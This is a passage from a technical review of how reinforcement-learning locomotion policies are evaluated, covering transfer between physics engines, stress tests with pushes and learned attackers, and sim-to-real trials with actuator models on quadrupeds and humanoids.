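Engines also store the body differently. According to its documentation, MuJoCo uses joint coordinates, so the two parts of a simulated knee cannot separate. Engines designed for games often give each limb its own position in space and hold the joints together with numerical corrections, which can cause inaccuracies in complicated bodies. By 2015, PhysX, Bullet and Havok had added some form of joint coordinates too. That year, MuJoCo's developers ran the same models in five engines and found that each engine did best on the kind of system it was designed for, MuJoCo on the robotics tests and the game engines on the tests that resembled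 games. The developers were judging their own product, but their findings give a good reason to expect results to differ between engines.

### Movements that failed in other engines

A policy's results can differ greatly between physics engines. In *PolySim*, Lei, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained policies to make a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid imitate 14 recorded movements, then tested them in four simulators without varying the physical parameters. An attempt failed if the average position error of the body parts exceeded half a metre at any point. The table shows the share of successful attempts.

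| Trained in | Tested in Isaac Gym | Isaac Sim | Genesis | MuJoCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isaac Gym | 1.000 | 0.321 | 0.229 | 0.500 |
| Isaac Sim | 0.143 | 0.957 | 0.600 | 0.036 |
| Genesis | 0.043 | 0.721 | 1.000 | 0.121 |

Policies almost always succeeded in the simulator they had trained in, but succeeded 30% of the time on average in the others. A success rate of 1.000 in Isaac Gym is therefore weak evidence that the same policy can perform the movement in Isaac Sim.

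Policies from Isaac Gym did better in MuJoCo, which has a different contact model, than in Isaac Sim, which uses PhysX as Isaac Gym does. Contact physics therefore doesn't explain the weaker results in Isaac Sim. Lei and colleagues matched the friction, motor gains, time step and body properties as closely as they could, but some difference in solver settings or in the motor model probably remained, and it seems to have mattered as much as the choice of engine.

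Lei and colleagues' proposed remedy is to train one policy in several engines at once. A policy trained in Isaac Gym, Isaac Sim and Genesis together succeeded in about 56% of attempts in MuJoCo, an engine it had not been trained in. That was 6.4 percentage points better than training in Isaac Gym alone and 52.8 points better than training in Isaac Sim alone. Lei and colleagues emphasise the larger gain, which is measured against the worst single engine.

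Adding a training engine did not always help. Policies trained in Isaac Sim and Genesis together had a success rate of 0.100 in MuJoCo, slightly below that of policies trained in Genesis alone. In Isaac Gym, the same combination gave a success rate of 0.400, far above that from either engine alone. Training in the engines one after another worked poorly because policies lost what they had learned in the earlier ones.

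For one movement, the group also tried ordinary domain randomisation, which varies an engine's parameters during training. Policies trained this way in Isaac Gym or Isaac Sim succeeded in 10% of attempts in MuJoCo, while the policy trained in three engines always succeeded. This supports the earlier argument that varying an engine's parameters does not remove its built-in errors, though a single movement is limited evidence.

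Lei and colleagues also trained policies in several engines with varied parameters and ran them on a real G1. All of them reportedly worked without further training. The paper gives no success rates for the robot and no comparison with a policy trained in a single engine, so the trial doesn't show whether the extra engines helped.

### Walking and dancing that carried over

Jia, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *UniLab*, got a very different result with the same humanoid. For each task, they trained one policy in a version of MuJoCo and another in MotrixSim, a newer engine, then ran each policy for 100 episodes in both. The table shows the change from the training engine to the other one.

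| Task | Trained in | Success | Return | Joint position error (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | MotrixSim | 1.00 → 1.00 | 408.4 → 405.5 | – |
| Walking | MuJoCo | 1.00 → 1.00 | 354.4 → 354.0 | – |
| Dance | MotrixSim | 1.00 → 1.00 | 45.3 → 45.2 | 2.17 → 2.19 |
| Dance | MuJoCo | 1.00 → 1.00 | 45.4 → 45.3 | 1.97 → 2.04 |
| Shuttle run | MotrixSim | 1.00 → 0.92 | 45.8 → 42.3 | 5.15 → 5.68 |
| Shuttle run | MuJoCo | 0.97 → 0.91 | 32.6 → 32.0 | 5.19 → 5.32 |
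| Wall flip | MotrixSim | 1.00 → 1.00 | 84.5 → 79.5 | 4.47 → 5.96 |
| Wall flip | MuJoCo | 1.00 → 1.00 | 80.6 → 77.4 | 4.31 → 6.20 |

The walking policies lost less than 1% of their return. Only the shuttle run succeeded less often. The wall flip kept a perfect success rate, but its joint error rose by a third in one direction of transfer and by 44% in the other, a change that the success rate alone would not have shown. Returns are comparable only within a row, because the policies from the two engines had different rewards.

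Task difficulty explains some of the contrast with *PolySim*. The walking policy from MotrixSim only had to walk straight ahead on flat ground at 0.4 to 0.7 metres per second, and it succeeded if it finished the episode without triggering the fall rule. The dance is a better comparison because it is also an imitation task, and it carried over almost perfectly. Scoring may explain part of the difference between the dance and *PolySim* results. A dance episode failed when the height of the torso, hands or feet was wrong by more than 25 centimetres, so a robot could drift sideways and still succeed. The same drift would probably count as a failure in *PolySim*.

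Domain randomisation is an unlikely explanation. The dance policies trained with noisy sensor readings but without random masses, pushes or motor gains. *PolySim* tested randomisation on only one movement, which still failed.

The engines are a more likely reason. MotrixSim uses joint coordinates, as MuJoCo does, though it has its own contact solver. Its developers describe it as highly compatible with MuJoCo's file format for robot models, which leaves less to translate by hand. The two engines are therefore more similar and easier to match than the simulators in *PolySim*, but the published results don't show how much each advantage contributed. If the dance policies were run in Isaac Sim and Genesis and failed there, the cause would be the engines or the matching, not the task.

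### Failures without exploitation

A policy can fail in a second engine because of a single default setting. The rotor, the spinning part of an electric motor, resists changes in speed, and gears multiply this inertia at the joint by the square of the gear ratio. A ratio of 10 adds 100 times the rotor's own inertia to the joint. Isaac Gym sets this added inertia to zero by default.

In *SKooP*, D'Elia, Zhan and colleagues (2026) trained a quadruped in Isaac Gym, with rotor inertia set to zero, to stand up and move on its hind legs. The policy failed in MuJoCo when they kept rotor inertia at zero, but none of the reported rollouts failed at 0.002 or 0.005 kg m². They don't explain why. Joints with almost no inertia can accelerate so fast that a simulation becomes unstable, and engines may differ in how well they handle this. A real motor always has some rotor inertia, so a failure at zero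 is weak evidence about control competence.

The policy still turned less accurately in MuJoCo. Its squared error in forward and sideways speed was similar in the two engines, but its squared error in turning speed was 1.8 to 3.2 times as high in MuJoCo. Some of that variation is probably noise, because two test conditions that appear to have identical settings gave turning errors of 0.17 and 0.23 in Isaac Gym. Even so, the error in MuJoCo was about 0.50 in both. The policy may have relied on an inaccuracy in Isaac Gym's physics, or turning on two feet may depend more on how an engine computes friction than moving forward or sideways does.

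A policy can also perform better in the second engine than in the one it was trained in. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Deploying Learning-based Quadruped Loco-Manipulation*, trained a policy in Isaac Gym for a Unitree B1 quadruped with an arm on its back, then ran it through the same 23-second series of commands in Isaac Gym and MuJoCo. With the arm held low, the average error in turning speed was 0.231 radians per second in Isaac Gym and 0.123 in MuJoCo. The body wobbled persistently in Isaac Gym but not in MuJoCo or on the real robot, so the training engine was misleading in this respect.

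MuJoCo had a different flaw, which let the robot's feet slide when it was supposed to stand still. Liu and colleagues raised the impratio setting from 1 to 100, which makes MuJoCo enforce friction much more stiffly. The sliding almost stopped, and the speed error while standing fell to 0.00, even though the policy hadn't changed. They call the low error artefactual because it came from unrealistically strong grip, not better control.

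They may be too critical of the new setting. A real robot that stands still doesn't normally slide either, and they report no measurement of foot slip on a real floor. But the case shows that a tester can improve a policy's score by adjusting the second engine. Someone who tries several friction settings and keeps the one in which the policy walks best reintroduces the optimizer's curse by selecting among settings instead of policies.

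### Agreement between engines

If a policy performs equally well in two engines, it does not rely on an error that only one of them has. It may still rely on an error that they share. In the 100-policy example, suppose a second engine has errors of the same size as the first, and let ρ be the correlation between the two sets of errors. The winner's expected lead in the second engine is then

5.6 × (1 + 4ρ) / 5.

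The 1 is the variance of the real returns, and the 4 is the variance of each engine's errors.

| Correlation of errors | Winner's lead in second engine | Winner's real lead |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 3.4 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 5.6 | 1.1 |

Nobody knows the correlation for real engines, but it is probably well above zero. Engines for robot training usually treat limbs and floors as rigid bodies, and by default they leave out gear play, motor heat and the time a motor takes to respond. Missing motor dynamics probably explain why Raffin and colleagues' SAC policy barely moved their real robot. The policy would probably have moved about as fast in a second engine with the same omission as it did in the first.

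The same limit applies to training in several engines. Lei and colleagues prove that a mixture of simulators can be closer to reality than any single one, but the proof assumes that reality is closer to some mixture than to each individual engine. Suppose a real foot slips one centimetre per step, while three engines predict three, four and five centimetres. Every weighted average of these predictions is between three and five, so no mixture is closer to the truth than the first engine alone.

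Agreement also covers only the conditions the tester tried. A cross-engine test usually keeps the normal starting pose and adds no pushes, so a walker that falls after a small push might still complete its usual stride in both engines, and a motionless Humanoid might collect its survival bonus in both. Results can also agree on a standard test when the real robot has a problem. In Liu and colleagues' simulations, turning errors with the arm held high were within 0.01 radians per second of those with the arm in the middle position, but on the real B1, the high position made the body shake.

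### Controls for a cross-engine test

A drop in return could mean that the set-ups don't match, that the policy fits the first engine too narrowly, or that it exploits an engine artefact. The tester can check the set-ups before running the policy, for example by hanging the robot in the air in both engines and playing the same motor commands. Nothing touches the floor, so any difference in the joint angles must come from the body, the motors or the time step. The tester can then compare friction by sliding a block across the floor in both engines.

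Another check is to run a reference controller in both engines. It could be a slow, conventional walking controller or the sine-wave controller from the open-loop experiments, as long as it works in the first engine. If it also falls in the second engine, the set-up is the likely cause. If it keeps walking and the high-scoring policy falls, the policy depends on something specific to the first engine. A single reference could succeed by luck, so it is better to test several policies with different returns. *Walk the PLANC* (2026) comes close to this for a humanoid on stepping stones. It tested its full policy, and versions with parts of the method removed, in a MuJoCo model with separately chosen dynamics and motor responses. The reduced versions stepped less regularly. All the versions faced the same mismatch, so this difference is informative, although the evidence is mostly pictures of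 the gaits.

Testing in both directions helps to interpret a failure. If policies trained in either engine fail in the other, the two set-ups are probably just different. If policies from engine A fail in engine B while policies from B work in A, A may be more forgiving or may contain something that its policies exploit. The tester should also change one thing at a time. In *PhySA* (2026), the runs in Isaac change only the engine, while those on a simulated G1 also change the body. No effect was significant in either set of runs.

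Briefly training the failed policy in the second engine can help show whether it was narrowly fitted to the first engine or exploiting it. If the return recovers, the motion is possible in the second engine and the policy only needed adjustment. If the return does not recover even after extensive training, the extra return probably depended on the first engine, or else the second engine has an error that prevents the motion.

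Two further checks use only the original engine, which avoids errors from converting the model to another one. The first is to shorten the physics step while keeping the time between the policy's commands the same. HalfCheetah normally receives a command every 0.05 seconds, which the engine simulates as five steps of 0.01 seconds. A tester can use ten steps of 0.005 seconds instead. If the cheetah slows down sharply, its speed depended on the step size, which has no counterpart in the real world.

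The other check is to add up the work that the floor does on each foot from landing to lift-off, by summing force times foot velocity times the length of the time step. A real, stationary floor cannot supply energy over a complete contact. A positive total would expose the kind of foot-tapping exploit described earlier, even if a second engine had the same error. Neither check can detect a missing motor delay or an unrealistic friction coefficient. Detecting those requires measurements from a real robot. RoboGauge, a suite of cross-engine tests, checked its scores against one.

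## Tests with pushes, rough terrain and altered dynamics

In a stress test, the tester keeps the same physics engine but changes the conditions, for example by pushing the body, roughening the ground, adding weight or corrupting the sensor readings. Such a test measures control competence more directly than the benchmark return does, at least within that engine.

### Types of test and their scores

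The size of a push is its impulse, which is force multiplied by duration. A force of 100 newtons for 0.2 seconds gives an impulse of 20 newton-seconds, enough to change the speed of an unsupported 50-kilogram robot by 0.4 metres per second. The tester pushes the robot from many directions and at different moments of the stride, because a robot that withstands a push with all its feet down may fall from the same push when one leg is in the air. A useful score is the largest impulse the robot survives in, say, 95% of attempts, reported separately for each direction.

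Terrain tests use levels of increasing difficulty, such as stairs with steps 5, 10, 15 and 20 centimetres high. The score is the highest level the robot passes reliably. Stairs, slopes and loose stones need separate scores, since a robot that climbs high steps may still slip on a gentle slope.

To test a policy with altered mass, friction or delay, testers pick several values of each quantity and measure the return at every combination. They simulate delay by giving the policy old readings. Three quantities with ten values each require 1,000 settings, and six would require a million, so testers rarely vary more than a few at once.

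Sensor tests add noise or a constant error to the readings, or freeze some of them. In the open-loop experiments, SAC's return collapsed when one unnecessary reading was corrupted.

All of these tests use disturbances that a person chose or a program drew at random. A tester can instead train a second policy, the attacker, to find disturbances that make the robot fall. The score is the smallest disturbance limit, in newtons or degrees, at which the attacker still succeeds.

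### Curves instead of averages

A single average over all tested conditions hides where a policy fails. A plot of return against disturbance size is more informative. It should mark the standard value and the range used in training, with a separate line for each training seed. A second plot should show the share of episodes that end in a fall, because the survival bonus can keep the return fairly high after the body has stopped walking.

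In this hypothetical example with invented numbers, two policies control the same walker, and a tester changes the mass of its torso.

| Torso mass (share of standard) | Return of policy A | Return of policy B |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 3,200 | 4,100 |
| 85% | 4,600 | 4,300 |
| 100% | 5,000 | 4,400 |
| 115% | 3,900 | 4,300 |
| 130% | 1,500 | 4,000 |

A benchmark run at the standard mass would rank A first by 600 points, but with 15% more mass, B leads by 400. With linear interpolation between the data points, A is better from about 81% to 109% of the standard mass, and B is better everywhere else.

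The average depends on which masses the tester includes. B has the higher average over all five masses, 4,220 to 3,640, but A has the higher average over the middle three, 4,500 to 4,333. An engineer who has weighed the torso to within 5% should choose A, and one whose robot will carry parcels should probably choose B. Both engineers can use the curve to decide, whereas either average would mislead one of them.

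### Training against an adversary

Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, used disturbances to train policies as well as to test them. Their method, RARL, trains a second policy, the adversary, which pushes on chosen points of the body, such as the Hopper's foot. Whatever reward r the main policy μ receives, the adversary ν loses, so the two are solving

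max over μ, min over ν, of E[Σ r].

The program trains one policy while holding the other fixed, then swaps them.

Pushes can prepare a policy for errors in the simulated body because such errors act like extra forces. If a part has mass m in the simulator but m + Δm in reality, Newton's second law gives (m + Δm)a = F, or ma = F − Δm·a. The real part therefore accelerates as the simulated one would under an extra force of −Δm·a. A policy that can handle any small force should cope with a small error in mass.

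Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per task with RARL and 50 with plain TRPO. On Hopper, the best policies had almost the same return under standard conditions, 3,590 with RARL and 3,614 with TRPO. The researchers then varied the torso mass and floor friction, which had been fixed during training. For most combinations of mass and friction on Hopper and HalfCheetah, the RARL policies had significantly higher returns. They also had a higher average return under standard conditions, so some of their advantage may come from more reliable training rather than robustness.

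### Standard algorithms in two robustness suites

Early robustness studies each used their own disturbances, so their results were hard to compare. Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024) proposed a standard set of tests in *RRLS*, the Robust Reinforcement Learning Suite. It varies up to three masses or friction coefficients in MuJoCo tasks and scores each policy by its average and worst returns over an evenly spaced grid of those values.

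Four of the methods they compared matter here, all built on TD3, a successor of DDPG. Plain TD3 trained only on the standard body, and a second version used domain randomisation. RARL and M2TD3 both used an adversary, and M2TD3's adversary chooses the physical parameters directly. The table gives the average return over the grid, then the worst, each averaged over ten seeds.

| Task | TD3 | Domain randomisation | M2TD3 | RARL |
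|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 2,600 / −124 | 7,501 / 20 | 5,577 / 2,323 | 4,651 / 960 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,351 / −546 | 6,170 / 2,211 | 4,001 / 2,032 | 207 / −212 |
| Hopper | 733 / 69 | 1,688 / 245 | 1,193 / 274 | 276 / 170 |
| Walker2d | 2,965 / 114 | 4,611 / 1,318 | 4,311 / 2,214 | 2,493 / 360 |

Plain TD3 did badly in its worst setting on every task. Zouitine and colleagues show its standard returns only as training curves, so we can't tell exactly how much it lost. But training with domain randomisation earned two to three times as much as TD3 on three of the tasks and 1.5 times as much on Walker2d, so at least some of the altered bodies could be controlled.

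Here too, the best method depends on whether results are summarised by the average or the worst case. Domain randomisation has the best average on all four tasks, while M2TD3 has the best worst case on three. RARL improved TD3's worst case on every task but lowered its average on every task except Ant. This is much less favourable to RARL than the result Pinto and colleagues reported, though they used TRPO and tested a different range of bodies.

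The suite's scores need careful interpretation. Zouitine and colleagues rescale each return so that TD3 gets 0 and M2TD3 gets 1. In the worst case on Hopper, a score of 1 is a return of 274, about what a Hopper earns by standing still for a quarter of an episode and then falling. The worst-case return also tends to be too low because it is the minimum of many noisy measurements, and a finer grid lowers it further.

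The test ranges are very wide. HalfCheetah's torso normally weighs 6.36 kilograms, but the test reduces it to as little as 0.1 and raises floor friction to as much as ten times the standard value. Hopper's torso normally weighs 3.53 kilograms, but the test varies it only between 0.1 and 3, so the grid never includes the body on which TD3 trained. The low scores do show that TD3's policies are specialised, but no robot is likely to face a torso with 2% of its normal mass. A curve over a range of 20% or 30% would be a better measure of the policies' competence.

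*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) covers more kinds of disturbance and more than 60 tasks. It can alter what the policy observes, the command that reaches the motors, or the body and its surroundings. The disturbance can be present during training or appear only afterwards.

One study added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.15 to the sensor readings or the commands on HalfCheetah. PPO's return fell quickly as the noise increased, especially when the policy had trained without it, and SAC's return also fell. The study shows these losses only in plots, without numerical values. The same amount of noise affects some sensor readings more than others. An error of 0.1 radians in a joint angle is about six degrees, which is large, but an error of 0.1 radians per second hardly matters for a joint that turns at ten radians per second. A fairer test would scale the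 noise to the error of a real sensor of each type.

For an Ant policy trained with PPO, adding noise to the commands every 50 steps lowered the return, and larger noise lowered it more. Gu and colleagues also had a large language model choose false sensor readings for the Ant, which lowered the return more than random errors between 0.2 and 0.8 did. Errors in that range are all positive, so they don't average out to zero and are more like those of a badly calibrated sensor than a noisy one.

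Gu and colleagues also varied gravity and wind for Ant, and torso and foot length for Hopper. They tested OMPO, a method designed for changing dynamics, rather than PPO or SAC, and its return still dropped significantly. The 2024 survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* describes both suites as relatively young, with limited adoption, so most papers that report a high return still don't report the return under changed conditions.

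### A learned attacker against strong quadruped controllers

Random tests can miss rare failures even when the disturbances are realistic. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, showed this on ANYmal, a four-legged robot. They first tested a simple policy that walks forward at 0.4 metres per second in simulation, pushing the robot's body with up to 100 newtons along each axis. They tried four standard tests: a constant push, random pushes that changed every two seconds, full-strength pushes in random directions, and single pushes lasting 0.2 seconds. None made the robot fall in 1,000 trials, but a learned attacker with the same limits made it fall every time.

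These results are compatible. If a robot never falls in 1,000 trials with random pushes, one can be 95% confident that its chance of falling in such a trial is below about 0.3%, but some particular sequence of pushes could still topple it.

The attacker is itself a policy trained with PPO. It receives a penalty for every step in which the robot has not failed, and small rewards when the robot tilts, shakes or overloads its motors. Shi and colleagues also tried rewarding it with the negative of the robot's own reward, as RARL does. That attacker made the robot track its commanded speed badly but did not make it fall. Because a robot can earn a low return without falling, an attacker that minimises return may not find the attacks that make it fall.

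They also had to discourage the attacker from switching between extreme forces, since real sensor errors do not behave that way. They limited how sharply its outputs could change, which made the attacks smoother but still effective.

The second target was a much stronger policy, which a team had used in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a robot competition in tunnels and caves. The attacker could change the commanded speed by up to 0.5 metres per second and the commanded turning rate by up to 0.5 radians per second, falsify the robot's estimate of its tilt and heading by up to three degrees, and push each foot with up to 15 newtons. Within these limits, no single type of attack made the robot fall, but every combination of two did, so the controller would have passed a test that applied one type of attack at a time.

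Shi and colleagues repeated the attack on a real ANYmal on flat ground, using only false commands and orientation errors because they could not reproduce the foot forces. As in simulation, the robot kept walking with errors of up to two degrees but lost its balance with errors of up to three, and they stopped the test before it hit the floor. The robot's orientation estimate had at times been wrong by almost three degrees while it walked indoors, but a sequence of such errors and bad commands as harmful as the attack's is probably rare.

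The attacker finds failures that most human testers miss. The group invited 100 volunteers with a background in robotics to topple the simple policy with a joystick, giving each five minutes. Three succeeded, and their attacks took 4 to 11.5 seconds on average. An attacker limited to similar information and five changes per second needed 1.4 seconds.

A successful attack is weak evidence that a controller is incompetent, since nearly any walker will fall to a strong enough attacker. Nor does it show that learning caused the fall, because Shi and colleagues also toppled a simulated Unitree A1 quadruped that used a conventional planning controller. How strong an attack must be to topple a controller is more informative. A policy trained with random pushes withstood larger forces than one trained without them, though it still fell.

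### Training on the test's disturbances

Shi and colleagues retrained the competition policy with the attacker present in 5% of episodes. New attackers failed to topple it, in simulation and on the robot, even with orientation errors of up to five degrees. The retrained policy also recovered on a wet whiteboard and a soft mattress, where the original quickly lost its balance. The attack did not involve these surfaces, so the improvement seems to extend beyond it, although the evidence is a few demonstrations rather than a count of trials.

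Another of their experiments shows how narrow such a repair can be. They trained a policy with pushes from the front and back only, and the first attacker toppled it by pushing it to the left. After retraining, the policy resisted pushes to the left, but a second attacker toppled it by pushing it to the right. Further retraining fixed this too. After the first retraining, a test that used only the first attacker would have missed the policy's weakness to pushes to the right.

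When policies are trained on a stress test, a high score on it can overstate competence just as a high return can. The comparison in *RRLS* has this problem because domain randomisation and M2TD3 trained on the same ranges that the test used. Their scores show that these methods can learn a known range of bodies, which is valuable if the range matches the robot, but not how the policies would handle an unanticipated change. One remedy is to keep some types of disturbance out of training, as Pinto and colleagues did with mass and friction. Another is to train a new attacker for each policy, though this takes more computation and the new attacker may be weak.

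Training against attacks can also make ordinary performance worse. In an extreme case, RARL averaged 207 on HalfCheetah, compared with 2,351 for plain TD3. Shi and colleagues warn that attacking too many of the training robots makes the policy overcautious, so they attacked only 5%. At that level they found no significant loss, and the average error in tracking commanded speed changed by less than 0.01 metres per second on every terrain. Lechner and colleagues are more pessimistic in their 2021 paper, *Adversarial Training Is Not Ready for Robot Learning*. Khor and Weng cite it, along with a later paper by the same group on the trade-off between robustness and accuracy, as evidence of the limits of adversarial methods. The loss in ordinary performance seems to depend heavily on how strong and frequent the attacks are, so a paper that reports improved robustness should also report the return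 without disturbances.

Simulated disturbances can also differ from the real ones they represent. Khor and Weng had a Unitree G1 humanoid walk over foam pads, baseballs and frisbees. In simulation, they replaced these objects with forces of up to 20 newtons on the ankles and feet. The simulated joints moved more randomly and over a wider range than the real ones did, so a policy could fail the simulated test because of motions that the real terrain never causes. In their experiments, adversarial simulation only weakly predicted the real-world ranking of policies.

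### Repeatable pushes on real robots

Tests on a physical robot avoid this mismatch, but they are hard to repeat. Researchers have usually pushed legged robots by hand, kicked them, pulled them with ropes, poked them with sticks or swung balls at them. Nobody can kick two robots exactly the same way, so a video of a robot surviving a kick is a poor basis for comparing controllers.

Weng, Castillo and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Standardized Disturbance Rejection Testing of Legged Robot Locomotion with Linear Impactor*, proposed testing legged robots with a linear impactor, a machine that other fields already use for standardised impact tests. It drives a ram in a straight line, so the tester can adjust a blow and repeat it. The team used a compressed-air impactor to test three controllers, including a commercial one, on the humanoid Digit. The robot walked in place while the machine hit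 it from the front.

Blows from one direction test only a small part of what can topple a walking robot, as the policy that resisted pushes to the left but not to the right shows. The pushing machine lets testers plot the share of falls against measured impulse on hardware, though with far fewer points than in simulation, because each fall risks damage. A tester could apply the same impulses in simulation and compare the impulse at which the robot starts to fall. If the two values differed widely, the simulator's stress tests would be unreliable for that robot, however many of them the policy had passed.

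## What happens when simulated policies run on real robots

Running a simulated policy on a real robot tests it against what the simulator is meant to represent, so a trial can expose errors that several physics engines share, such as missing motor delays. In the trial on an elastic quadruped, the SAC policy moved 95% slower on the robot than in simulation. Other trials have gone much better, mostly because researchers measured their robots' motors and designed the rewards for those robots.

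### Two maps of the same quadruped

Mouret, Koos and Doncieux (2013), in *Crossing the Reality Gap*, measured the mismatch between a simulator and a robot unusually thoroughly. Their robot was a small quadruped with eight motors, simulated in the Bullet engine. Each motor followed a sine wave,

angle = 75° × (±p₁ − p₂ sin(2πt − φ)).

The number p₁ sets the angle around which a joint swings, and p₂ sets the size of the swing. The sign and the phase φ were fixed for each motor, so an evolutionary algorithm only had to find p₁ and p₂, each between 0 and 1. The algorithm's score, called fitness, was the distance covered in ten seconds.

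The researchers ran the evolution ten times in simulation and tried each winner on the robot. The winners covered an average of 1,294 millimetres in simulation, with a standard deviation of 55, but only 411 on the robot, with a standard deviation of 425. Because the ten simulated scores were nearly equal, they were little help in predicting which gaits would work on the robot. The controller did not respond to its surroundings and had only two adjustable numbers, so using a simple controller evidently does not protect against simulator errors.

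With so few parameters, Mouret and colleagues could map all the possible gaits. They tested 5,500 settings in the simulator and 5,500 on the robot, where the tests took about 15 hours of walking, and interpolated between them. The simulated map has four main peaks, while the real one seems to have only one. The best gaits on both maps covered about 1,500 millimetres, so the simulator did not exaggerate how far the robot could go, but most of the settings that worked well in simulation did not work well on the robot.

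One peak on the simulated map partly overlapped the peak on the real one. Many gaits there covered more than 900 millimetres both in simulation and on the robot, about as far as hand-tuned gaits. In another region, gaits scored high in simulation and very badly on the robot, so the engine's error favoured a whole family of gaits. Mouret and colleagues attribute the mismatch mainly to slipping feet, which the engine modelled poorly, and to unstable gaits, in which small errors grow quickly.

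### The transferability approach

Their remedy was to learn where the simulator could be trusted. They gave each tested gait a transferability score, based on how closely the robot's path matched the simulated one. Since testing every gait on the robot would defeat the purpose of simulating, they predicted most of the scores from about ten trials:

1. Evolve a population of 40 gaits in simulation, favouring both long distances and high predicted transferability.
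2. Every 20 generations, run the gait that differs most from the others on the robot.
3. Compare its real path with its simulated path and update the predictions for all gaits.
4. After 200 generations, set a minimum transferability and choose the gait above it that travels furthest in simulation.

The method predicts an untested gait's transferability by averaging the measured scores, with more weight on similar gaits. Similarity depends on three simulated quantities: the distance covered, the average height of the body and its final heading. Height is useful because many simulators make robots jump unrealistically when they hit the ground. After a gait with such jumps fails on the robot, the method predicts low transferability for others that jump as high.

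The gaits chosen this way covered nearly the same distance on the robot as in simulation. They also went further on the robot than gaits from any alternative method, including evolving gaits directly on the robot with 20 trials and fine-tuning the best simulated gait with ten steps of local search on the robot. But they covered less than the 1,500 millimetres that the best gaits reached on either map.

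Mouret and colleagues also tried predicting the real distance directly from the same few trials, but this did not significantly improve on evolution on the robot. Predicting distance requires a model of how the whole body moves, whereas a crude rule such as "fast leg movements don't transfer" may be enough to predict a mismatch. But their problem was easy, with two parameters and many good solutions. Ten trials would cover far less of what a neural network with thousands of weights can do.

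### Actuator models

More recent work has focused on the motors. In a basic simulation, each joint immediately receives exactly the torque that its PD controller outputs. A real motor has friction, a heavy rotor and a torque limit, and it receives commands late. An actuator model is a formula or a neural network that reproduces these effects in the simulator.

Jie Tan and colleagues built such a model for Minitaur, a small quadruped, in 2018, and combined it with simulated delays and domain randomisation. In 2019, Jemin Hwangbo and colleagues instead trained a neural network on recordings from the motors of the much larger ANYmal. That took about four minutes of data with torque measurements, according to Bjelonic, Tischhauser and Hutter (2025), in *Towards bridging the gap*, who replaced the network with a short formula. In slightly simplified form, each joint obeys

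I·q″ + d·q′ = sat[P(q* − q + b) − D·q′] + τ_f.

Here q is the joint angle, q′ and q″ are its speed and acceleration, and q* is the requested angle. P and D are the known settings of the PD controller, and "sat" caps the torque at the motor's limit. Each joint has its own unknown inertia I, damping d, dry friction τ_f and angle sensor offset b. All joints share one unknown delay, so a robot with 12 joints has 4 × 12 + 1 = 49 unknowns.

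Bjelonic and colleagues find these values by hanging the robot in the air and swinging its joints at steadily rising frequencies for about 20 seconds. They replay the same commands in 4,096 simulated copies of the robot, each with different values, and the optimizer CMA-ES adjusts the values until the simulated joint angles match the recorded ones. The fitted delay for ANYmal was 7.5 milliseconds.

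They then trained three ANYmal policies with identical rewards and without randomising the robot's dynamics. One simulation had no actuator model, another used a later version of Hwangbo's network, and the third used the fitted formula. They commanded each policy to walk forward at one metre per second on the real robot. The policy trained without an actuator model lost control within about three seconds, and a crane had to catch the robot. The other two both walked at about 0.85 metres per second.

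Only the actuator model differed, which is good evidence that leaving it out caused the fall. The result doesn't show that every policy needs an actuator model, since domain randomisation might have compensated, though Bjelonic and colleagues think this would have taken a great deal of randomisation. The failed policy could still turn on the spot on command, so it might have passed a gentler trial.

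Using the policy trained with the fitted formula, ANYmal also walked 4.1 kilometres around a running track on one battery charge. This is far better evidence of competent walking than a short video, although a flat track tests little besides endurance.

### What accurate motor models still miss

An accurate model of each motor may not be enough if the simulator connects the motors to the leg incorrectly. In some robots, a motor near the hip drives the knee through a linkage. Many simulators replace the linkage with a separate motor at each joint. Hong, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap in Parallel-Link Leg Mechanisms*, worked out what this simplification omits.

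In their leg, the first motor turns with the hip angle q₁, and the second turns with the sum of the hip and knee angles, q₁ + q₂. If J₁ and J₂ are the motors' inertias after gearing, their kinetic energy is

½J₁(q₁′)² + ½J₂(q₁′ + q₂′)².

When the hip swings and the knee angle stays fixed, q₂′ is zero and both motors spin. The hip therefore has to move an inertia of J₁ + J₂, but the simplified simulator includes only J₁. Hong and colleagues measured 0.0162 kg m² for each motor, so the simulator omits half of the motor inertia at the hip.

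They restored this inertia, the matching damping and the inertia of the linkage itself. When a quadruped walked in a circle, the difference between simulated and real motion fell from 17.3% to 9.9% of the command. Greater detail didn't improve every measurement. In a test in which the robot pitched its body in place, correcting only for the motors reduced the error in ground forces by 65.1%, compared with 62.4% when they also corrected for the linkage.

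Hardware limits outside the legs can also make a robot slower than its simulation. Bjelonic and colleagues trained an ANYmal policy to run, and it reached about four metres per second in their fitted simulation but only about three on the robot. The robot's battery could not supply more current, and the simulation did not model the battery. A reward for speed would have given the policy a higher return in simulation for speed that the robot could not reach.

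### Correcting a simulator from four minutes of walking

Tests in the air do not measure what happens when the feet touch the floor. One could instead adjust the simulator until it reproduces a recording of the robot walking, but walking is so sensitive to small differences that even a good simulation soon diverges from the recording. A moment-by-moment comparison would then show large errors that have little to do with the simulator's accuracy.

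*Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching* (Dao and Fern, 2026) avoids this by ignoring the order of the readings. Suppose a simulated knee has angles of 10, 20 and 30 degrees, and the real knee has angles of 32, 12 and 25. Sorting the real angles gives 12, 25 and 32, which differ from the simulated ones by 2, 5 and 2 degrees. The average difference, 3 degrees, is the one-dimensional Wasserstein distance. After rescaling the data, Dao and Fern compute this distance for each joint's position, speed and command, average each of the three over the joints, and add the results.

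Researchers recorded 64 four-second walks by a Unitree Go2, a dog-sized quadruped. In the simulator, they added a small neural network for each joint to correct its torque, and used the optimizer CMA-ES to adjust the networks to reduce the distance between the simulated and recorded walks. They then trained the original policy further in the corrected simulator.

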